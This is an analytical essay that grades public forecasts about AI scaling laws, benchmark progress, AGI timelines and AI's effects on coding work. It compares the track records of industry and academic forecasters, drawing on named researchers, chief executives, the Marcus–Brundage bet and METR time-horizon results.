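Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, overturned the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the computing power should mean about 3.2 times as much of each. They predicted from this that DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher was four times too large for the computing power used to train it. To test the prediction, they used the same amount of computing power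 to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and more than four times Gopher's data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Its 67.5% on MMLU was the June 2022 result that Hypermind's forecasters had missed by ten percentage points, so part of their error came from DeepMind finding a better way to use the same computing power.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the earlier mistake partly to the learning rate, which sets how much a training program changes the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower it toward the end of a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, before the learning rate had fallen. A model scheduled to stop at that point would have done better, so the measurements distorted the team's estimate of how much data a model needs. Many of the team's models were also very small, with fewer than 100 million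 parameters, and the true curve bends slightly at larger sizes. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of DeepMind's data and disputed the confidence intervals, which indicate how precise the estimates were.

The mistake was expensive because developers trained GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG on roughly 300 billion tokens each, far too few for their size by the later estimate. Industry labs gave the bad advice, followed it and corrected it, all within about two years.

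OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a more direct test of the loss claim. OpenAI fitted a curve that levels off at a minimum loss to the final losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's main training run began, and without looking at its partial results, the company used the curve to predict very accurately the model's final loss on internal OpenAI code that was not in the training data.

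OpenAI's forecast doesn't meet the rule that a forecast must be public before its outcome is known. OpenAI disclosed it together with the result and could have kept quiet about a failure. It also withheld the model's size and computing power, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. The test is still good evidence that loss was predictable over four orders of magnitude. OpenAI said it hoped registering predictions before large training runs would become a common goal, but few public reports on later models have included such predictions. Companies still had no agreed way to compare their curves in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a common measure of loss.

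Industry therefore has a good record of predicting loss, apart from its advice on how to allocate computing power. Academics made hardly any numerical forecasts of loss to compare with industry's.

### Benchmark skills

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% on MATH, which was the score of a doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics. They concluded that relying on larger models alone would be impractical and that progress would probably need "new algorithmic advancements".

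The paper's GPT-2 results are enough to reproduce the estimate. The score rose from 5.4% at 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% at 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Gaining another 33 points at that rate would take 26 more tenfold increases, or about 10³⁵ parameters in total. Extrapolating over 26 orders of magnitude from a gain of 1.5 points is fragile, but the conclusion only required the true number to be impractically large.

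Fifteen months later, Google announced Minerva, described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). The researchers took PaLM, a general language model, and trained it further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. They also had it write out its working, produce many solutions to each problem and give the most common answer. They reported results at three model sizes, so readers can separate the effect of size from that of the other changes.

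| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Scaling alone raised PaLM's score on MATH to only 8.8%. The score rose by about four points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, PaLM would have needed roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ parameters to reach 40%, which is far below the Berkeley estimate but still about 50 million times the size of the largest PaLM. The smallest Minerva scored higher than the largest PaLM with less than a sixtieth of the parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right that scaling alone would not be a practical way to do well on the benchmark.

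Hendrycks and colleagues were wrong about how hard the advances besides scaling would be. They had written that models could not make effective use of their own step-by-step solutions, and had found that writing the steps first lowered accuracy. Minerva then broke the record on MATH with a method that included writing out the steps. It was also trained on extra mathematical data, which was not a new algorithm. Hendrycks and colleagues had already shown that such data helped a small model. A reader in 2021 would reasonably have expected slow progress on MATH, but by 2026 competition mathematics no longer separated the best models.

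In the same paper, the Berkeley group predicted that larger models would solve most other text-based tests, including a difficult one on logic, if trends continued. This was a fairly bold forecast for 2021, and it has held up well.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, was more broadly sceptical. In his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", he argued that scaling laws were observed regularities that might stop holding, that they measured word prediction rather than understanding, and that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. He set no threshold or deadline, so the essay can't be scored strictly as a forecast. If he meant that test results would soon stall, he was wrong within months. Minerva appeared in June 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the problems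 in FrontierMath's hardest tier. He may also have meant that larger models would still make mistakes no competent person would make. That was a safer prediction, but benchmarks are less good at measuring such mistakes.

Some industry researchers also doubted that anyone could predict skills from scale. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues, mostly from Google and DeepMind with some from Stanford, defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that simple extrapolation from small models could not predict such abilities.

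In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right 80% of the time, it will get the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 90% per token the figure is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. The model may have improved smoothly, but its score seems to jump. A measure that gives partial credit would have shown the improvement earlier.

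OpenAI's work on GPT-4 gives some support to both groups. Besides loss, the company predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It measured the average logarithm of the success rate, which improves smoothly, whereas a pass-or-fail score might jump. It also left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six levels of difficulty. The predictions were accurate or nearly so for five levels, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

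On another task, Hindsight Neglect, a simple extrapolation would have wrongly predicted a decline in performance. The task asks whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Smaller models had got worse at it as they grew, but GPT-4 did much better. Researchers were still looking for tests whose results they could predict from scale when *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* appeared in 2024. Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict this way because they depend on the probability the model assigns to the particular wrong answers offered, as well as to the right one.

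Scores generally rose with scale, so those who expected them to keep rising were right. But the successful numerical predictions covered problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve. Nobody in industry or academia has shown that a scaling curve can reliably predict when a model will first do something that no smaller model can do.

### General intelligence and the end of pre-training

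By 2024 the argument had moved to how much further scaling could go. Raia Hadsell of Google DeepMind wrote in the abstract for an ICLR talk, *Learning through AI's winters and springs*, that the field had "yet to hit the ceiling of scaling dividends". In June 2024 Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, his doctoral student, published the essay "AI scaling myths". They accepted that scaling laws predict loss, but denied that the laws predict which new abilities will appear. They thought companies were close to running out of good training data, and that scaling alone had virtually no chance of producing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities.

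Six months later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to found Safe Superintelligence, made the same point about data. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, according to CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He argued that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet".

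DeepMind's correction to Kaplan's 2020 advice made the shortage of data more pressing. A run with 10,000 times the computing power of Chinchilla, which trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, would need about 17 trillion tokens under Kaplan's advice and 140 trillion under DeepMind's.

Sutskever believed existing data could still take AI further, according to Low (2024), which reprints a report from The Verge, though many people took him to mean that progress was about to stop. In April 2023, while he was chief scientist at OpenAI, he had already said that much of the progress up to GPT-3 came from scaling and that "things will change a little bit", according to Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023). He had a commercial reason to say so in 2024, because his new company had less money for computing power than its rivals, but his earlier remark makes that a less likely explanation.

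Ilya Sutskever's prediction about pre-training had no deadline and remains unresolved. Developers still pre-train their models in late 2026, and OpenAI's proposal for a common measure of loss suggests they still care how well it goes. Sutskever also predicted that future systems would reason and act as agents, according to Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*. They do, but he deserves only a little credit because OpenAI had released o1 three months before he spoke.

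The best-known survey on whether scaling will produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey accompanied a report that a panel of 24 researchers worked on from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025).

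This total can't show whether industry and academia differed on scaling, although many people quote it as the academic verdict. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies, which means about 90 company respondents and 385 others. If everyone answered the question, about 361 people doubted that scaling would be enough. All of them could have come from outside industry, but the total is equally consistent with three-quarters of the company respondents sharing that doubt.

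The survey question is also hard to resolve because it had no deadline and covered all current AI approaches, not only language models. Someone who counted reasoning training as a current approach in early 2025 was answering a different question from someone who thought only of larger models. The panel's reasons are easier to check. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weak long-term planning and the lack of continuous learning and human-like memory for events. The length of task that models can complete has since grown quickly, which is evidence about planning but little about learning or memory.

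AAAI (2025) also found that 75% of respondents agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluation was holding back AI research. Someone who thinks this can accept every benchmark record since 2025 and still doubt that general intelligence is close. Sutskever, by then his company's chief executive, took a similar view in November 2025. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he called language models' ability to generalise "inadequate" and was puzzled that models with such good test scores did so badly in practical use.

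### Did reasoning training save the forecasts or refute them?

Sceptics of scaling can answer the results of 2025 and 2026 by saying that scaling did run into trouble and that the later gains came from training models to reason. Sébastien Bubeck has said that OpenAI reached research-level mathematics through much research besides scaling, which supports their argument, as does the comparison between PaLM and Minerva.

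Reasoning models are consistent with forecasts that scaling alone would not be enough, which Hendrycks and colleagues and Narayanan and Kapoor made explicitly. They are much harder to reconcile with an essay announcing that deep learning was hitting a wall, because they are still deep learning systems. Enthusiasts also can't count a new record as a success for scaling alone when developers changed the data and the training method at the same time. Even GPT-4 was not a clean test of size, because OpenAI included some of the practice problems from a school mathematics benchmark in its training data.

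Reasoning training did not replace scale either. Minerva's best score doubled between its smallest and largest versions, although all of them had specialised training and wrote out their working. Reasoning training also needs computing power, which may become its limit. If it already uses as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold or a hundredfold would raise the total 5.5-fold or about 50-fold. The post on Sutskever's interview makes the same assumption but puts the rise in the total at about tenfold or a hundredfold, which is too high because pre-training would not have to grow. Even a 50-fold increase would be very expensive, so the question of diminishing returns now applies to reasoning training too.

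The scores for each sector depend on which claim is at issue:

| Claim | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Loss keeps falling | Right, but gave bad advice on model size and data before correcting it | Too few numerical forecasts to score |
| Benchmark skills follow | Mostly right on HumanEval; no reliable way to predict new abilities | Right that scale alone would not solve MATH; too pessimistic about how soon other methods would |
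| General intelligence follows | Unresolved, and researchers disagree | Unresolved, and most of those who have spoken publicly doubt it |

Industry has predicted loss better than academia in large part because it has more access to models and computing power. OpenAI could train small models on the same system as GPT-4 and use the results to predict its loss. DeepMind could train 400 models to check another company's advice. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and training in 2024, according to Epoch AI. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues could not train GPT-3 on their own collection of practice problems because OpenAI's interface didn't allow it. A year later, Google trained a model three times as large on similar data and broke the record. The academics might have made a better forecast if they had been able to run that experiment.

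The reason for industry's accuracy hardly matters to a government deciding whom to believe about next year's loss curve. It matters more for questions that no private run can answer, such as whether scaling leads to general intelligence, because access to those runs is then much less useful. Even for predicting capabilities, access has not reliably helped. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss from runs 10,000 times smaller, but its staff did not foresee that one of their models would win an Olympiad gold medal two years later.

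Companies could make their private scaling predictions checkable without revealing them early. Before a training run, a company could publish a cryptographic hash of its forecast, a short code that hides the text but lets anyone confirm later that the text hasn't changed. If companies did this for every large run and later released every forecast, including the wrong ones, outsiders could score these forecasts by the same rules as everyone else's.

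## Named researchers' predictions of capabilities and human-level AI

Scaling forecasts mostly come from papers with fitted curves. Predictions of human-level AI usually come from individuals, often in interviews or on social media, and these are the predictions people quote when arguing about whom to trust. Many can't be scored because they have no deadline or rely on phrases such as "smarter than any human" that have no agreed test.

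The table lists 14 claims, each with a known speaker and date and an outcome that an outsider can at least partly check. Several come from Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review that collects and grades such claims. "Too fast" means the speaker expected more progress than happened. The verdicts are as of the end of November 2026.

| Speaker and date | Employer that day | Claim | Deadline | Outcome so far | Verdict | Confidence |
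|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | Meta and New York University | A model trained on text will never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | None ("never") | Chatbots soon answered such questions | Too slow | High |
| Jacob Steinhardt, July 2022 | University of California, Berkeley | Probability ranges for MATH and MMLU scores | June 2023 | 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts | About right | High |
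| Richard Ngo, spring 2023 | OpenAI | Ten abilities, each more likely than not | End of 2025 | Between two and seven achieved | Depends on the reading | Low |
| Terence Tao, 2023 | University of California, Los Angeles | AI, used properly, will be a trustworthy co-author in mathematics | 2026 | More or less met | About right | Low |
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | xAI, chief executive | AI will surpass any single human's intelligence | End of 2025 | Did not happen | Too fast | High |
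| Miles Brundage, December 2024 | Independent | AI will do 8 of the 10 tasks in his bet with Gary Marcus | End of 2027 | Not yet | Open | – |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | Anthropic, chief executive | AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all things | End of 2027 | Not yet | Open | – |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | OpenAI, chief executive | Developers will probably reach AGI in President Trump's second term | January 2029 | Not yet | Open | – |
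| Gary Marcus, 2025 | None (professor emeritus, New York University) | No single system will do more than 4 of the 10 tasks | End of 2025 | Perhaps one done | Right | Fairly high |
| Miles Brundage, 2025 | Independent | AI will become able to cause a very serious incident | End of 2025 | No strong sign of it | Too fast | Medium |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | xAI, chief executive | Superintelligence in 2025 or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not by late November | Too fast | Fairly high |
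| Demis Hassabis, August 2025 | Google DeepMind, chief executive | AGI in five to ten years | 2035 | Not yet | Open | – |
| Julian Schrittwieser, September 2025 | Anthropic | Models will work autonomously for eight-hour days | Mid-2026 | Met at 50% success, missed at 80% | Depends on the reading | Medium |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | Non-profit | Median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon | End of 2026 | About 12 hours by February | Probably too slow | Medium |

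### Research staff at AI companies

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed a scale for AI based on human working time. A "t-AGI" is a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. He thought the models of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. He also listed ten things he thought AI would more likely than not do by the end of 2025.

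One of the ten predictions clearly failed. Ngo expected AI to beat any human at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes, but at the end of 2025 the best model completed only 72.6% of the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld test. Two other predictions probably came true. Ngo expected models to design, code and distribute simple apps without help, which they could do by then. Ngo also expected 5% of American adults to report several romantic or sexual interactions with a chatbot, which is plausible given that LEAP's organisers put daily use of AI for companionship and emotional support at 6% of adults.

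The other seven predictions have no agreed test. Ngo expected AI to do better than most peer reviewers, generate coherent five-minute films and write "award-winning" short stories. He also expected it to write better business plans than any individual human could, on average across all the firms that have hired the consultancy McKinsey, but nobody has run that comparison. Depending on how strict the grader is, anywhere from none to five of the seven could count as correct.

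Ngo also correctly predicted that the best humans would still be better at writing novels, robustly pursuing a plan over several days, making scientific breakthroughs and typical manual labour. If "more likely than not" meant 60% for each of the 14 predictions, his Brier score is between 0.20 and 0.27, depending on the grader, compared with 0.25 for assigning 50% to every prediction. He had set a later deadline because he expected other people to apply stricter standards, and said that he really expected mostly about two years. That estimate was more clearly too early. He said that he used no OpenAI-specific information, so his list doesn't test whether access to private results helps.

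In the comments, Ngo guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, or double every 5.4 months. This was a good forecast of the growth rate METR later measured, which was slightly less than two doublings a year over the long run and about three a year recently. But starting from one second, Ngo's rate put coherent work over several days six or seven years away. METR estimates GPT-5's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, far above what Ngo's curve implies for 2025, the year the model was released. The measures differ because METR tests mostly software tasks with automatic scoring, while Ngo meant most cognitive tasks.

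Julian Schrittwieser made a narrower forecast, that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. The podcast episode *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?* discussed the post in which he predicted this and introduced him as a researcher at Anthropic. He did not specify a success rate, and whether he was right depends on which rate is used. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so at a 50% success rate the forecast came true months early. At 80% it was wrong, because the best horizon in May was only 3 hours and 6 minutes.

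The miss at 80% is more certain than the hit at 50%. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour horizon at 50% ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true value could be below eight. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Correcting an error that large could raise the 80% horizon to about seven hours, still under eight, or lower the 50% horizon to about five. Counting failed human attempts raises horizons by another 28–47%, so the 80% horizon would pass eight hours only with both corrections.

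METR's horizons measure the difficulty of tasks, not an agent's working time, and results on its tidy, self-contained tasks don't carry over directly to a company's own research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from company data that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He also found that a METR-style horizon inferred from general capability scores would be nearly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure. Schrittwieser may therefore have been only a few months early on METR's kind of task but wrong by a factor of about 30 on real research work.

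Cotra's own forecast seems to have been too low. In January 2026 she expected the best 50% horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40. Less than two months later she called her software forecasts much too conservative. If the 12-hour horizon from February doubled every four months, it would exceed 60 hours by the end of December. But METR has called values above 16 hours unreliable on its older tasks, so the final error in her forecast may be hard to measure.

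### Chief executives

Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to "superset the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025". Marcus, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, quotes a similar prediction Musk made earlier that year. Taylor judged the claim mostly false, though she noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. "Increasingly likely" could describe a rise from 5% to 10%, but Musk said "probably" in his spoken version, so it is still fair to judge the prediction.

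Marcus offered to bet against Musk's spoken claim, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Wadhwa and Marcus had made a similar offer in 2022 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Neither offer led to a bet, so Musk never had to agree with an opponent on what "smarter" meant.

In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". He defined it as being smarter than any human at anything, so one skill at which people are still better would prove him wrong. METR reported two possible counterexamples in an update on 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were worse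 than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Musk has also put the chance that AI will exceed all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%, a forecast that would receive a very large penalty under logarithmic scoring if it proved wrong.

Amodei predicted in January 2025 that "by 2026 or 2027" AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Anthropic later predicted that systems matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. In November 2026, after an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's AI research, METR reported that human researchers remained in control and used the models mostly as research assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR also estimated that Anthropic's models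 had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's prediction may well prove wrong, but Amodei's deadline is more than a year away.

Altman's and Hassabis's predictions have even later deadlines. Altman said that AGI would "probably" arrive in the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Hassabis said in August 2025 that it might take five to ten years, possibly nearer five. By contrast, the median LEAP expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. LEAP's demanding definition requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Altman and Hassabis may be using easier definitions, which would explain part of the difference.

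Company forecasts can also be too cautious, even when the company has an obvious reason to talk up its technology. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. In May 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the unit distance conjecture, a larger discovery than the company had forecast for that year.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, Altman announced internal goals of having an automated AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

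This is weak evidence of accurate forecasting, because OpenAI set and defined the goal, then measured and announced the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, also reports that between March and October the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A task that takes a few days is at least twice as long as any in those groups.

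OpenAI's announcement could still be true, because its definition allows human direction and these figures count only what agents did alone. But the goal is hard to miss if people may help as much as necessary. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

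The overall success rate also depends on the choice of tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. An even mix of the two would give a success rate of 52%, and one monitoring task for every nine coding tasks would give about 30%. OpenAI alone chose the mix. It deserves credit for publishing monthly figures and saying that humans are still central to its research, since that allowed Naam and others to challenge the more ambitious interpretations.

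An outside panel could make the March 2028 goal a better test by setting the tasks, the amount of human help allowed and the pass mark well before the deadline.

### Academics

Steinhardt's forecasts for June 2023 are the best-documented success in the table because he published full probability distributions almost a year ahead. In a June 2023 essay, "What will GPT-2030 look like?", he expected the models of 2030 to be superhuman at tasks including coding, hacking and mathematics. AI has since advanced quickly in all three, but nobody can score the essay fairly before 2030.

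Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has long argued that language models can't plan. His group's 2024 position paper, "LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks", proposed pairing a model with separate programs that check its plans. His claim that language models can't plan has no deadline and concerns what they can do in principle, so it doesn't meet the inclusion rule.

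Kambhampati's group tested OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. The model solved nearly all of the standard block-stacking problems, which earlier models often failed, and about half of the same problems when they were disguised with unfamiliar words. Kambhampati treats reasoning models such as o1 as a different kind of system from the language models he criticised, so the result does not necessarily contradict his original claim. But that claim would have been wrong as a prediction that chatbots would still be poor at such problems a year later.

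Marcus publishes predictions for each coming year and later scores them himself. His totals have the same weakness as OpenAI's verdict on its research intern, since he chooses the claims and decides whether they came true. His prediction for 2026 that domestic robots would be "all demo and very little product" is open to dispute because "very little" is vague.

Taylor's independent verdict on one of Marcus's 2025 predictions is better evidence. Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage by the end of the year, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none could do any reliably. Taylor thought AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task, so Marcus was right by a wide margin. But the prediction was fairly safe, because it would have failed only if a system had mastered at least half of a difficult list within a year.

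### Forecasters who don't fit one sector

In January 2022, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Ordinary chatbots could soon answer questions about this correctly. He had offered the example as something a text-trained model could not learn, though he might reply that a correct answer doesn't prove understanding.

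LeCun made a prediction that proved much too slow, and whether it counts as an industry error or an academic one depends on how he is classified. The sector rule puts him in a separate category for people who work in both. He has since left Meta to start a company but is still a professor at New York University, so his current posts would also put him in that category.

François Chollet has spent most of his career in industry, although people often quote him alongside academic sceptics. He worked at Google until November 2024, then co-founded the AI company Ndea and the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. Depending on their date, his forecasts could therefore be classed under industry staff, company founders or non-profits. He seems to be winning his bet with Christian Szegedy about superhuman mathematics by 2026, but the result won't help to compare the sectors because both men come from industry.

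### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed their bet on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
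4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or with a non-expert user.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays in the same way.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries in the same way.
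10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Judges chosen by Marcus and Brundage will decide the outcome, with broad discretion. A task counts if AI could do it with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but using ten completely separate systems would not count. The two men later made the mathematics task easier, and it now requires success on 20 out of 20 papers that rely on results already in formal libraries.

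The loser of the bet donates to a charity of the winner's choice, giving $20,000 if Brundage loses and $2,000 if Marcus does. In an ordinary bet at those odds, Brundage would break even at a 91% chance of winning. To reach 91% with ten independent tasks of equal difficulty, he would need about an 89% chance on each. Success on one task makes success on others more likely, so he probably needs less than that on each. The odds also overstate what Brundage risks, because both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, and the bet decides only who picks the charity.

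Brundage had left OpenAI that October after six years and described himself as an independent policy researcher. Marcus described himself as an author and scientist, and his emeritus title is not a university job. Under the sector rule, the bet is therefore between two independents rather than between industry and academia.

The judges have not yet ruled on any task, but Taylor counted at most one in Brundage's favour as of the end of 2025. Brundage can miss no more than two tasks, so even if he gets all the others, he needs at least one of the three that require prize-calibre work. In METR's November 2026 results, models did worse at tasks that need judgement than at coding. This suggests that those three are still a long way off, though METR did not test books, screenplays or major discoveries.

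In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On a related question, they gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030. They evidently expected AI to do some of the tasks, but not eight of them in three years. These forecasts predate nearly all the progress of 2025 and 2026.

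### Counting the errors

Four of the 14 claims in the table are still open. The breakdown below covers the other ten, including the two that are nearly due. Marcus appears as an academic because people usually cite him as one.

| Group | Too fast | Right or about right | Too slow | Depends on the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry research staff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Chief executives | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
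| Academics | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Employed in both sectors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-profit or independent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Industry forecasters made two clear errors and academics made none. Both errors were Musk's, and both predicted faster progress than occurred, so excluding chief executives leaves industry with no clear errors. The two remaining industry forecasts, by Ngo and Schrittwieser, look too fast under strict grading and about right under generous grading. Counting Marcus as independent, as the sector rule requires, leaves academia with two forecasts.

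Under strict grading, all four industry claims predicted faster progress than occurred, and none of the three academic claims did. If the seven claims were a random sample, a split that complete would happen by chance once in 35 times. Without Musk's two claims, the chance rises to one in ten, and generous grading would then show no difference between the groups. These figures are not proper significance tests, because the claims are not a random sample and Musk's two are nearly the same prediction.

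The groups also answered different questions. Industry speakers predicted that AI would reach some broad level of ability. Steinhardt predicted benchmark scores, Tao made a cautious claim about one field, and Marcus said that something would not happen within a year. Predictions like Marcus's usually come true for any technology, and a forecast of no change would have matched his. Schrittwieser and Ngo might well have agreed with him if asked the same question.

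Taylor's longer list has the same bias toward bold claims. She graded twelve predictions about 2025, and nine overestimated what would happen. Without those by Musk and Amodei, seven of ten still did, so the tendency isn't confined to the heads of large AI companies. Taylor cautions that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. Forecasts were more often too low in the benchmark contests, where organisers put the same questions to everyone.

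The table omits two underestimates of AI progress by Alexander Wei, one made as a doctoral student and one at OpenAI, because he described them publicly only after the outcomes. Including them would add one to each sector and shift the overall count toward underestimates.

A reader of Taylor's review suggested automatically collecting and grading every checkable prediction made by about a hundred prominent commentators. That would stop the collector from picking memorable claims, but the commentators would still choose which expectations to make public.

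## Predictions about deployment, productivity and jobs

A forecast about deployment can be wrong even when it correctly predicts what the models can do, because firms may be slow to adopt them and workers may gain little from using them. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) describe economic predictions about AI as joint forecasts of what the systems can do and how they spread. Such predictions are also harder to resolve than benchmark forecasts, because no single body measures AI use worldwide and the organisations that try count different things.

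A forecast that "a quarter of the economy will use AI by 2026" could be right or wrong depending on whether the scorer counts firms, workers, working hours or spending. For example, if an economy has 90 firms with 5 workers each and 10 firms with 500 each, and only the ten large firms use AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 92% of workers are employed by a firm that does. The US Census Bureau's headline figure counts firms. The share of American firms using AI, measured with the same question throughout, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026.

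### Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In a well-known forecast from March 2025, Dario Amodei said he thought a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" was three to six months away, and that in twelve months AI might be writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Fortune (2025) reported on 13 March that he had spoken that week, so the six-month deadline fell in mid-September 2025 and the twelve-month one in mid-March 2026.

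Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. He was discussing programming in general, and Fortune took him to mean all code. The reading most favourable to him covers only Anthropic's code. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research used that reading in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a little over seven months after the forecast. It estimated that AI was writing about half of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into shared code, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. AI's share of all useful code at the company, including scripts run once and discarded, was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. These estimates rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees.

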